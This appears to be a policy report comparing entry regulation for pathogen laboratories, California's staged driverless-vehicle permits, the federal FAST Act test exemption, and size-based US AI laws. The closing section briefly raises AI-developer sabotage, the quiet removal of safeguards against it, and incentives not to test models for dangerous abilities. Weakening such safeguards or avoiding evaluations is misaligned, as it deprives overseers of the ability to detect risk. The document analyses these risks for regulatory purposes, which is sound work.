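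Regulators responded in 2017 by adding rules on how laboratories inactivate agents. A laboratory must now validate its inactivation procedure, review it every year and investigate any failure. The scientist in charge must sign a certificate that accompanies each transfer of inactivated material. This is closer to artifact approval than to entity certification, although the laboratory, not the government, issues the certificate.

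In July 2019 the CDC suspended work with select agents at the Fort Detrick institute where Ivins had worked. A flood in 2018 had damaged the institute's steam system for sterilizing wastewater, and it had switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors found mechanical problems with the new system, staff who did not follow procedures, and gaps in training. The CDC knew of no release outside the laboratories. It allowed some work to resume in November 2019, and the institute returned to full operation the following spring.

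This case is better evidence for inspections than for the initial certificate. One of the country's most experienced pathogen laboratories had let its containment practices slip, and regulators discovered this before anyone was known to have been hurt. They were also able to stop work there, even though it is a military institute that contributes to national defence. However, the suspension halted research on dangerous diseases for months.

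### The laboratory in Reedley

Regulators can inspect only the laboratories they know about. In December 2022, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Prestige Biotech, a company that dealt in medical test kits, had an unlicensed laboratory inside. When officials searched the building in 2023, they found nearly 1,000 mice and containers with labels for at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, hepatitis viruses and the malaria parasite.

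The CDC found no select agents in the warehouse, so the company had apparently not needed to register with the program. A congressional committee later criticized the agency for failing to test samples and reported that one freezer was labeled "Ebola". Either the program did not cover the pathogens in the warehouse, or the CDC missed a select agent that the program had no record of. The discovery depended on an officer who enforced building rules.

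Other cases besides Reedley show that coverage is incomplete. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a government notice, authorities have learned of at least 100 cases since 2003 in which an unregistered facility had a select agent or toxin. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the program covers complete genomes that can produce a listed virus, but not shorter sequences that may also be dangerous.

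### Research after the 2002 law

Critics have long argued that the rules could make the public less safe. According to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that restrictions might hinder research on treatments and vaccines and so leave society more vulnerable to biological attack. The 2010 executive order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also mentioned concerns that the "cost and complexity of compliance" could discourage legitimate work.

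In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, M. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues looked for such effects. They compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola virus before and after the new laws, counting the papers published each year, the researchers who wrote them and the rate at which new authors entered the field. They also used joint authorship to map collaboration between organizations.

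By these measures, research grew after 2002. New authors continued to arrive, and the networks grew to include more organizations and closer collaboration. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that registration did not close the field to newcomers. A new author may have joined a university that had been handling anthrax for decades, and the study did not measure how many small companies considered applying and gave up.

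The cost of research also rose approximately two- to fivefold, based on the number of papers published per million dollars of funding, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*. Elizabeth Casman, who co-wrote the study, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that the average for anthrax fell from 17 papers per million dollars before 2002 to 3 afterwards.

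The rules may not have caused all of this decline. Government spending on biodefence rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, and some of it paid for buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which may produce few papers or take years to do so. A rapid increase in funding can also support less productive projects. The study covered only two agents, and a count of papers does not measure their value. The study shows convincingly that each paper cost more, but it can't separate the effects of vetting from those of the spending boom.

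Some of the rules' costs would clearly burden small laboratories more. A university with ten research groups can share one responsible official, one alarm system and one set of plans, while the vaccine company must pay for all of these to study a single bacterium. Part 73 lets the company compete on the same formal terms as an established laboratory, but the company would pay more per project.

### Federal funding rules in 2026

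Recent US policy has tightened control over risky experiments but left the Select Agent Program's regulations unchanged. In May 2025, an executive order suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, replaced the earlier federal policies on such work. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as research that could both produce certain results, such as an agent that spreads more easily or resists a vaccine, and seriously harm society.

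Scientists must state in writing whether a proposed project could meet this definition. If it might, they and a review panel at their institution must assess its risks and benefits. A new federal board must also review the project before an agency can fund it. The institution's panel needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, which small institutions may find harder to arrange. The board may audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered. After a violation, an institution can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

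The new policy therefore bases oversight on the experiment, but makes institutions partly responsible for identifying which experiments are covered. How reliably they can do this will depend on how clear the definition is. Even some scientists who favour stricter regulation fear that its vague wording will make the rules more confusing, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

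The policy gave agencies until mid-October to create the federal board and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to establish their panels. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, kept on hold the projects it had identified as potentially dangerous, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

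NIH has also proposed vetting institutions more broadly. Its current biosafety guidelines apply to research with genetically engineered material, and institutions must register a biosafety committee. A draft released in August 2026 would extend the rules to natural pathogens that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). Each institution would have to promise to comply and provide information about its procedures. NIH would have to approve this assurance, which would last four years. The agency accepted comments on the draft until October 19.

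Both policies work mainly through federal funding, as does a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening beyond federal grantees. The July policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get federal money later. A private company that isn't seeking federal money, like the one in Reedley, would have little reason to comply.

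## Automated vehicles in California: permits earned in stages

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California must first test its cars with a person at the wheel, then test them without one, and then apply to use them commercially. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each stage. New companies can therefore build a track record on public roads, under conditions that loosen as the record grows.

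The first testing rules took effect in September 2014, and the DMV could issue driverless permits from April 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted a broad revision of the rules that sets minimum test mileages, requires companies to argue in writing that their vehicles are safe, and allows heavy trucks for the first time.

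Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, only a "manufacturer" can hold a test permit, but the term includes anyone who installs automated driving technology in an existing vehicle. A start-up with a few modified cars can therefore qualify. The company must give the DMV the identification number and software version of every test vehicle, so the DMV certifies the company but also scrutinizes its product to some extent. After testing, the company may pass a vehicle on to another permit holder, a dismantler, a research institution or a museum, but it generally can't sell one to the public unless it has removed the automated technology.

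### Testing with a driver

An applicant must prove that it could pay $5 million in damages for deaths, injuries or damaged property, through insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. The amount has not changed since the first rules, which Autoblog (2014) described. The application fee, which covers ten vehicles and 20 drivers, has risen from $150 for one year to $3,600 for two years.

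Most of the personnel checks concern driving records. A test driver must have held a licence for the past three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault accident that injured or killed someone. A conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years disqualifies a candidate. The company must also give its drivers training that includes practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and join a state program that alerts employers to changes in a driver's record. In May 2022 the DMV revoked the test permit of the start-up Pony.ai for failing to monitor its test drivers' records.

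Before taking the vehicle onto public roads, the company must test it in controlled conditions that resemble its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours the system is designed for. The company itself decides whether the results are good enough.

Since April 2026, a company must also describe its safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The DMV lists 14 elements, some of which apply only to later stages. Several concern the organization more than the car. For example, the company must describe how it investigates crashes and how it manages safety risks, with examples of incidents it has detected and dealt with.

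The California DMV does not ask for all the underlying evidence. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this material can be highly technical and extensive, and that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. Reviewers may consult outside experts, but they start from the company's own account of its evidence. This is still a stronger check than the federal one. According to the law firm Covington, federal regulators have invited voluntary safety self-assessments for nearly a decade without approving or commenting on them, and companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions.

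### Testing without a driver, then deployment

Before applying for a driverless test permit, the maker of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles in automated mode with a test driver, on public roads throughout the intended operating area. Vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles, which helps companies that build small shuttles. Vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more that carry goods need 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of which may be driven in other states.

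The company must report its mileage and the previous year's collisions, system failures and hard braking. It must certify that the vehicle can operate without a driver. It must also certify that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, unless federal law exempts the company from them, as it does some established carmakers. Finally, the company must notify local authorities, train emergency workers and maintain a communication link to every vehicle.

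Remote staff partly replace the test driver. A remote driver, who can steer or brake the vehicle, needs an individual permit and must meet the same driving-record standards as a test driver. A remote assistant, who sends guidance to the vehicle but doesn't drive it, needs a licence and must be trained for each type of request.

The company needs a deployment permit for commercial use. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles of testing, this time without a driver, for a light driverless vehicle and another 500,000 for a heavy one. A light vehicle that will always have a driver can skip the driverless stage. The DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington notes that the rules do not define this phrase, so the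 DMV has considerable discretion.

| | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Driverless deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior public-road miles, light vehicles | None | 50,000 with a driver | A further 50,000 without a driver |
| Prior public-road miles, heavy vehicles | None | 500,000 with a driver | A further 500,000 without a driver |
| People the company must train | Test drivers | Remote staff | Remote staff |
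| Application fee | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,275 |
| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | Until suspended, revoked or surrendered |
| Paying passengers | No | No | Yes, but robotaxis also need state utility commission approval |

A driverless test permit is valid only while the company also holds a permit to test with a driver, so a company that loses the driverless permit can go back to supervised testing.

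### Reports, police notices and penalties

The DMV used to require companies to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system. It dropped these "disengagement" reports in 2026 because they gave little insight into safety. A cautious driver who took over early made the company's record look worse.

Companies must now report takeovers only when a malfunction prevented the system from driving reliably. They must also report mileage, driverless vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane, and hard braking on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Companies have some room to interpret what counts as a malfunction, but much less room to dispute a measured deceleration. These requirements began 120 days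 after the regulations took effect, which is late August 2026 if counted from the day of adoption.

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the vehicle's behaviour seemed dangerous. The testing rules set no fine for a notice, but it gives the DMV a record that doesn't depend on the manufacturer noticing or admitting a mistake.

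New emergency requirements for light driverless vehicles also took effect on July 1. Companies applying for or renewing a driverless test permit must certify that remote staff will answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. The companies must also be able to direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

If something goes wrong, the DMV can reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area, or require it to put drivers back in its vehicles. It can also suspend or revoke a permit. It normally gives 15 days' notice before taking away a test permit and 30 days for a deployment permit, but can act immediately against an imminent hazard. The company can demand a hearing.

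### Uber leaves for Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in automated Volvos in San Francisco without a test permit, although about 20 other companies had one. Each car had a test driver. Uber argued that the law covered only vehicles that could drive without human monitoring, which its cars could not. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week after the launch. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no test permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the company.

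On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving, and the test driver was looking at a phone.

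The board concluded that the driver's inattention was the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

California's permit might not have prevented the crash. Uber obtained one in March 2017 and still held it when Herzberg died. California checked drivers' records and required training, but neither could ensure that a driver would keep watching the road night after night. Uber had recently reduced its crews from two people to one, and California required only one. The 2026 rules might have exposed more problems, because they require a company to describe how it manages safety before its first test on a public road, and investigators found that Uber's test division had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

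Uber's move shows more clearly what happens when neighbouring jurisdictions have different rules. California kept an unlicensed tester off its roads, but Uber continued testing in Arizona and put people there at risk instead. Arizona could also stop a company, and Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but the state had no permit process that would have required it to examine Uber's operation beforehand.

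California has since closed the loophole that Uber tried to use. Under the current definition, a vehicle can count as an autonomous test vehicle even if a person is monitoring it. It also covers vehicles that are meant to drive themselves, even if they cannot yet.

Truck developers have had their own reason to work outside California, which did not allow heavy automated vehicles until April 2026. In 2023 the governor vetoed a bill that would have kept heavy driverless trucks off the state's roads (Mishra, 2026), and the DMV then began work on rules to allow them. Other states were competing for the business. *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026) reports that Kodiak AI, a truck developer, completed a program on an Ohio interstate this spring, its first operational deployment outside the Sunbelt.

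Accepting up to 400,000 miles driven in other states is a sensible response. Truck companies don't have to start again in California, but they must give the DMV the same reports on that driving as California would have required, so they can't leave out the bad parts of their record. The rules may still change, because the California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have promised to challenge them in court.

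### Cruise loses its driverless permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had obtained all three permits by 2021. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

Cruise met with the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to rely on the footage to show what happened, that connection problems had interfered, and that they had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had sent the federal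 road safety regulator a false report that omitted the dragging.

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless test permits with immediate effect, on the grounds that its vehicles were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide, including in states that had not ordered it to stop. General Motors ended its funding for Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

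The DMV could therefore act quickly once it decided to, without banning Cruise from testing altogether. But Cruise's cars had stayed on the road for three weeks after the crash, partly because the DMV didn't have the full story. A regulator needs good information to use its power to withdraw permits well, and much of that information comes from the company whose permit is at risk. Punishing concealment separately from the crash gives companies a reason to be frank even when the facts count against them.

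The 2026 rules give the DMV more ways to get information. It can formally request video and a full description of an incident, and can suspend a company that doesn't respond in the time or manner specified. It can also suspend a deployment permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. A remaining weakness is that the rules require vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the crucial footage in Cruise's case came afterwards.

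Cruise's cars had also driven several million miles without a driver before the crash, dozens of times what the new rules require for deployment. That driving had not exposed the software's dangerous response to an unusual accident.

### Who has climbed the ladder

CalChamber Alert reported 50 holders of permits to test with a driver in early 2018. Streetsblog California's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light-Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019) reported that 65 companies had test permits in December 2019, but only Waymo, Google's sister company, could test without a driver. The number of companies with permits to test with a driver later fell, while a small group advanced to later permit stages.

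| Date | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2019 | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| May 2021 | About 55 | 8 | 1 |
| 2025 | About 30 | About 6 | 3 |

The first deployment permit went to Nuro, a delivery-vehicle start-up founded in 2016, ahead of Waymo, Cruise and every traditional carmaker. Nuro was a newcomer, but it had raised about a billion dollars. Mercedes-Benz received a permit in 2023 for a system that needs a driver ready to take over.

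Many of the companies that left were rich. Uber sold its automated driving division in 2020, Argo AI closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped backing it, and Apple gave up its permit in 2024. The cost and difficulty of the technology seem to have been their main obstacle. California had no minimum mileages before April 2026, so they can't explain the decline, and the counts can't yet show whether the new minimums deter small companies.

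A rough calculation suggests that, for light vehicles, the mileage requirements mostly cause delay. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 50,000 miles takes 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. Ten cars could finish in five 40-hour weeks. If each driver cost $50 an hour, the total would be $100,000, which is small compared with the cost of developing an automated car. Permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), so the requirement is about half a percent of that total.

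The mileage requirement is harder to meet with trucks. Driving 500,000 miles at 50 miles per hour takes 10,000 hours, or 25 weeks for ten trucks that each run 40 hours a week. The company must then repeat the distance without a driver before deployment. A start-up with two trucks running the same hours would need more than two years for the first stage alone.

A company with a driverless test permit must drive another 25,000 supervised miles for a light vehicle, or 250,000 for a heavy one, before it can apply to make certain changes. These include entering a new area, operating at different hours and adding a vehicle model. A large fleet can cover the distance in days, while a company with two cars may need months.

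The safety case may be a bigger obstacle to entry than the mileage requirement. A company must prepare it before it begins supervised testing, and much of the work is the same for two cars as for 200. The DMV has ten business days to tell an applicant for a test permit whether its documents are complete, but no deadline for judging their content. A start-up has to pay its engineers while it waits.

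Higher mileage minimums would not necessarily improve safety much. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Testing for the minimum 50,000 miles can reveal frequent faults, but it can't show that fatal crashes are rare. A minimum high enough to show that would exclude almost every company, since even Waymo didn't pass 100 million driverless miles until 2025.

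## A federal road-test exemption reserved for established carmakers

A new company can get a test permit in California, but the permit does not exempt its vehicles from federal rules on vehicle design. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and windshield wipers, and several are written for vehicles with a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces these standards, and a company generally may not sell noncompliant vehicles or operate them on public roads. In 2015 Congress created an exemption for road tests, but only for companies that were already making compliant vehicles for the American market.

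The exemption is section 24404 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, which became law on December 4, 2015. It is now 49 U.S.C. 30112(b)(10).

### Who may use it

The U.S. Code lets a manufacturer put a noncompliant vehicle on the road "solely for purposes of testing or evaluation" if it agrees not to sell the vehicle afterwards. Before December 4, 2015, the manufacturer must also have:

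- made vehicles certified to all applicable federal safety standards and distributed them in the United States;
- sent the Department of Transportation the identification details that vehicle manufacturers must file;
- if applicable, named an agent for service of process, meaning someone who can receive legal documents on its behalf.

A company that qualifies does not have to apply for the exemption or get NHTSA's permission to test, though NHTSA advises it to tell the agency about its tests. The exemption sets no limit on the number of vehicles and does not require insurance, trained drivers or a test plan. According to NHTSA's *Interpretation ID*, a May 2022 letter from the agency's chief counsel, the exemption covers only vehicles built in the United States. State testing rules still apply, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect.

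Because the deadline has passed, no new company can qualify, however many cars it sells. Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks, has sold more than 100,000 vehicles since its first customer deliveries in 2021, but it could not use the exemption. A company that sold a few hundred certified cars in 2014 and has made none since apparently could.

### What the conditions reveal about a tester

Past production is the most demanding condition, but a company can meet it without any official having examined its work. NHTSA does not approve new models in advance; manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency later tests a selection of them. A company's safety record doesn't matter either, so a carmaker with a long history of recalls can still qualify. Federal law also counts trailers and motorcycles as motor vehicles, so the exemption, read literally, would let an established trailer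 manufacturer test a driverless car.

Experience with the standards is useful for some tests. A carmaker trying out new headlights needs to know what the existing rule protects against, and its engineers probably do. Established carmakers have less of an advantage in testing an automated driving system, because the standards mostly concern the vehicle's equipment and not how well it drives. For example, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that the brake standard sets a stopping distance but does not address whether the brakes come on at the right moment. NHTSA treats that as a separate question about the driving system.

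Accidents during automated driving tests also suggest that manufacturing experience is a weak safeguard. Volvo had decades of experience when it built the car in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, but Uber ran the test. *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (Canis, 2021) notes that federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber. Cruise filed a false crash report even though its parent company, General Motors, has made cars for more than a century.

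The other two conditions help the authorities reach a company after something goes wrong, and have little to do with its competence. A manufacturer must file its name, its address and the kinds of vehicle it makes. Foreign manufacturers, which might otherwise be hard to sue or penalize, must also name an agent. A newcomer could complete this paperwork quickly today, but the 2015 deadline would still exclude it.

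The promise not to sell a test vehicle keeps future buyers from getting a noncompliant car, but it doesn't protect pedestrians who cross in front of one during a test.

### The case for the 2015 line

Congress does not appear to have explained why it limited the exemption to established carmakers. The exemption covers all motor vehicles and does not mention automation, so legislators may have been thinking mainly of ordinary prototypes, which established carmakers need to drive on real roads before the design is final.

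A reasonable defence of the rule is that a company with certified vehicles on the market knows the standards and has something to lose. It usually has factories and other assets that a court can seize, and NHTSA can damage its business by ordering recalls. A start-up with one prototype might close after a serious crash and leave the victims without compensation. The rule is also easy to administer, because officials can check eligibility against existing records without judging anyone's engineering. The fixed date also prevents a company from certifying a single trailer and then claiming the right to test an unconventional car.

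These arguments support some eligibility test, but not a permanently closed group. Congress could prevent evasion by requiring, for example, five years of certified production, which would eventually admit companies like Rivian. It could protect victims more directly by requiring insurance, as California does. Regulators looking for companies that test automated vehicles carefully would learn more from how a company trains its drivers and investigates its crashes.

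### Other routes to the road

A newcomer can avoid the problem by installing its technology in an ordinary car that already meets the standards, as many robotaxi companies did at first. The car has to keep its steering wheel, pedals and other equipment for a human driver, so this approach does not suit a company that wants to design a vehicle from scratch. Such a company needs one of two other exemptions, which NHTSA can grant or refuse.

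| Route | Who may use it | What NHTSA decides first | Vehicle limit | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST Act test exemption | Manufacturers that met the conditions before December 4, 2015 | Nothing | None | Testing and evaluation |
| Demonstration exemption | Established companies and newcomers | Whether to grant it, and on what terms | Depends on the terms | Research, demonstrations and similar uses, without fares |
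| Part 555 exemption | Established companies and newcomers | Whether the application meets a legal ground and serves the public interest | 2,500 a year on most grounds | Sale or commercial service |
| Compliant vehicle | Established companies and newcomers | Nothing | None | Any use that state law allows |

The law on demonstration exemptions lets the government exempt a vehicle for purposes that include research, training and demonstrations. NHTSA used this power to run an exemption program for imported automated vehicles, and in 2025 opened it to vehicles built in the United States. Applicants need no production history, but they cannot charge for rides.

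Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations covers temporary exemptions for vehicles that a company wants to sell or use commercially. An application must rest on at least one of four grounds:

- complying would cause the manufacturer substantial economic hardship;
- the exemption would help it develop or evaluate a new safety feature;
- the exemption would help it develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle;
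- the vehicle would be at least as safe overall as one that complies.

The hardship ground is open only to small manufacturers, those that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in their most recent year of production, and the exemption can last three years. But the company must prove that it tried in good faith to comply, and NHTSA, in its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, asks for balance sheets and income statements from the previous three years. A company that deliberately left out the steering wheel would struggle to show that it had tried to meet rules written for human drivers. The other three grounds are open to manufacturers of any size, but exemptions on those grounds are limited to two years and 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. Companies can apply to renew.

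The Reason Foundation's *Congress Should Modernize Regulatory Authorities to Support Automated Vehicle Development* contrasts the 2,500-vehicle limit with the hundreds of thousands of vehicles that established parcel carriers operate. The limit seriously constrains a national business but constrains testing much less, because a start-up is unlikely to need 2,500 prototypes.

Evidence is a bigger problem for newcomers. A company that seeks an exemption on the basis of overall safety must submit a detailed analysis showing that its vehicle is as safe as a compliant one, and road tests could help support that analysis. An established carmaker can run those tests under the FAST Act before applying, as the manufacturer in the chief counsel's 2022 letter planned to do with its automated vehicles. A newcomer with the same design must rely on simulations, private tracks and modified ordinary cars,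 unless it first obtains a demonstration exemption.

That manufacturer also wanted to use its test vehicles commercially once it had a Part 555 exemption. NHTSA saw the logic of this, since the test vehicles would be identical to the exempted ones. But its regulation covers only vehicles made after an exemption takes effect, and the agency said it would need to amend the regulation to remove doubt about whether the test vehicles would qualify.

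### How Zoox got permission

Zoox, a robotaxi company founded in California in 2014, had not yet made any certified vehicles when Congress passed the FAST Act. It was designing an electric carriage with two facing rows of seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Amazon bought the company in 2020.

Zoox first tried to avoid the exemption process. In 2022 it certified that its vehicle met the federal standards, and in early 2023 it began carrying employees on public roads in California. NHTSA then investigated whether the certification was valid. The dispute ended in August 2025, when the agency gave Zoox the first demonstration exemption for an American-built vehicle and Zoox agreed to remove its claims of compliance. In September, Zoox began offering free rides to the public in Las Vegas.

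In September 2025 Zoox also applied for a Part 555 exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA asked for public comments in March 2026 and received more than a hundred by the April 10 deadline. Covington reports that supporters included Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several groups representing disabled people, while labour organizations and some individuals were critical.

NHTSA granted the exemption on July 29, about ten months after Zoox applied. Roy (2026), in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, reported for Reuters that Zoox may put up to 2,500 vehicles into commercial service in each of the next two years but may not sell them to the public. Zoox must also file extra reports on crashes and on vehicles that stop inappropriately on the road, and NHTSA can change the conditions based on how the vehicles behave.

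An established carmaker could have tested the same vehicle on public roads without any of these steps. NHTSA's review of Zoox was also much more informative than the FAST Act's conditions, because the agency examined the vehicle, gathered outside opinions and set terms for its use. If such a review is worthwhile for a vehicle without a steering wheel, it is hard to see why a company that sold cars before 2015 should be excused from it, even for a test.

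Zoox is weak evidence that a small company could follow the same route, since Amazon could pay for years of development without fare income. Nuro is somewhat better evidence. In February 2020, less than four years after its founding, it obtained the first exemption for an automated vehicle, which covered three standards. But Nuro was well funded too, and its small, slow delivery vehicle carried no passengers. Established carmakers were not guaranteed an exemption either. General Motors applied for one in 2022 for Cruise's purpose-built robotaxi, the Origin, and withdrew the application in 2024 before receiving a decision.

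NHTSA has since tried to make the process faster and more flexible. Its 2026 interim guidance describes "operational authorizations", which set out where and how a company may run its exempted vehicles. The agency can issue the first authorization with the exemption and expand it as the technology improves. This resembles California's staged permits and lets NHTSA approve a newcomer for limited operations before the agency has evidence about every city and road.

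### Attempts to move the line

Congress had not changed the 2015 cutoff by late November 2026, and NHTSA cannot change it alone because the date is in the statute. The agency has instead widened the other routes, but in June 2026 it abandoned a Biden administration proposal to vet operators more directly. Companies could have joined a voluntary program, known as AV STEP, in which independent assessors would have reviewed their safety management. According to Covington, industry comments suggested that few would take part, and safety advocates thought a voluntary program would not be comprehensive enough.

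The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* is the most ambitious proposal in Congress. It would delete the 2015 deadline and extend the test exemption to makers of automated driving systems, automated vehicles and their components. These companies would need no production history and would only have to agree not to sell or lease what they had tested. NHTSA could also let testers carry paying passengers or freight, with limits on matters such as mileage and revenue.

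The bill would end the advantage of established carmakers without adding a better check on who is fit to test. It would separately require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, but NHTSA would see it only on request and would not have to approve it. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that a draft of the bill would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 in February to advance the bill, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) reported in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement on the bill by mid-June.

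A narrower bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, has had much more support. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) would extend the test exemption to vehicle equipment, which could help established parts suppliers, but it would keep the 2015 deadline. Newcomers might gain more from another provision, which would give NHTSA one year to decide on exemption requests.

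House leaders planned to combine the narrower bill with a large transport funding bill, and that package was still in dispute in the autumn. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) described a campaign against the funding bill on November 18.

NHTSA could make the exemption less important by changing its vehicle safety standards. Between March and June 2026, it proposed to drop or adapt requirements on gear displays, windshield wipers, tire labels and brake pedals for vehicles that have no manual controls. If it completes these and similar changes, a start-up could build a car that has no steering wheel but complies with federal law, and test it on the same terms as General Motors.

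## AI laws that pick out developers by size

The FAST Act gives established carmakers a privilege that newcomers cannot get. The first American laws on advanced AI instead place duties on the largest developers and exempt most small ones. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, under which a company has fewer duties if it falls below thresholds for computing power and revenue. No company has to prove its competence before it trains or tests a model.

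### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan made their case for entity-based regulation in July 2025, less than three months before California acted. They were responding partly to SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of at least $100 million. They accept that laws often need proxies, but consider training compute a poor one because it no longer tracks capability closely.

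Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained to reason before answering. It outperformed other leading models in mathematics and programming. It also did better with more time and computing power to work on a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming and almost certainly would not have been covered by SB 1047.

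Training compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or try a technique that turns out to be useless. A law has to say which of these operations count. If states answer differently, one may cover a model that another exempts, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to choose the most favourable counting method. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, compared this to splitting up bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. They also noted that legislators liked compute thresholds because they automatically exempt developers that can't afford enormous training runs.

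That exemption shrinks as computing gets cheaper. A typical data-centre chip from 2023 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. Chips four times as fast at the same price would cut this to $35 million, which many start-ups could afford. A regulator could keep raising the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect training compute to become a worse measure.

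A law could instead apply to developers whose AI systems have dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring the company under the law.

They also argue that some risks come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a new training method, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build its own powerful models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly remove an internal safeguard against sabotage. If it used a model to trade on financial markets, the risk would depend on its staff and trading strategies as well as on the model. Two models can also be more dangerous together, for example if one is a highly capable agent and the other is weaker but knows unpublished facts about biological weapons.

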